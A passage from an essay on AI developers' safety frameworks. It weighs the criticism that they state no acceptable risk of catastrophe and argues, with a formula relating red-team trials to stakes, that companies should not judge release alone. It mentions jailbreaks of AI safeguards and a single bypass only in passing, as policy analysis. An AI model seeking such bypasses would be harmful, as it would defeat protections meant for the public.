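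The central objection in this criticism still holds, because none of the three current frameworks states an acceptable probability of catastrophe, but part of the criticism is out of date. Collman and colleagues wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to collapse "within days or minutes" of release, but a determined expert now reportedly needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-protected models. Anthropic's current policy also requires the company to assess the absolute remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

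The usual defence is that demanding proof would forbid every release, which is true if "proof" means showing that no attack can succeed. Anthropic made a similar argument when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a single bypass. But Collman and colleagues ask for an estimate of the risk, which can be uncertain, and a rule about when to stop. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared, so most companies already accept the idea of stopping and the disagreement is about what should trigger it. Collman and colleagues also suspect that honest estimates would show the risk to be unacceptable. Companies that disagree could respond by publishing their figures.

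A better defence of omitting figures is that they might mean very little, which is why the avionics standard sets no numerical requirements for software errors. Still, a rough figure stated with its assumptions gives critics something more specific to dispute than the word "acceptable".

How strong the evidence must be depends on the stakes. Let G be the benefit of a release, L the loss if the safeguards fail catastrophically, and p the probability of that failure. The release is worthwhile if

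pL < G, or p < G/L.

If the loss would be 100 times the benefit, p must be below 1%, and 300 clean trials could support that if they resembled real attacks. If the loss would be a million times the benefit, p must be below one in a million, which would take three million such trials, more than any red team could carry out. So it can be reasonable to accept a failed search for weaknesses as sufficient evidence that safeguards against petty fraud are adequate, but not that safeguards against a pandemic are.

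The formula also suggests a reason companies should not make this decision alone. If a company receives the whole benefit of a release but would bear only 1% of the loss, it will be willing to accept a probability of failure 100 times too high. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which of their arguments are adequate.
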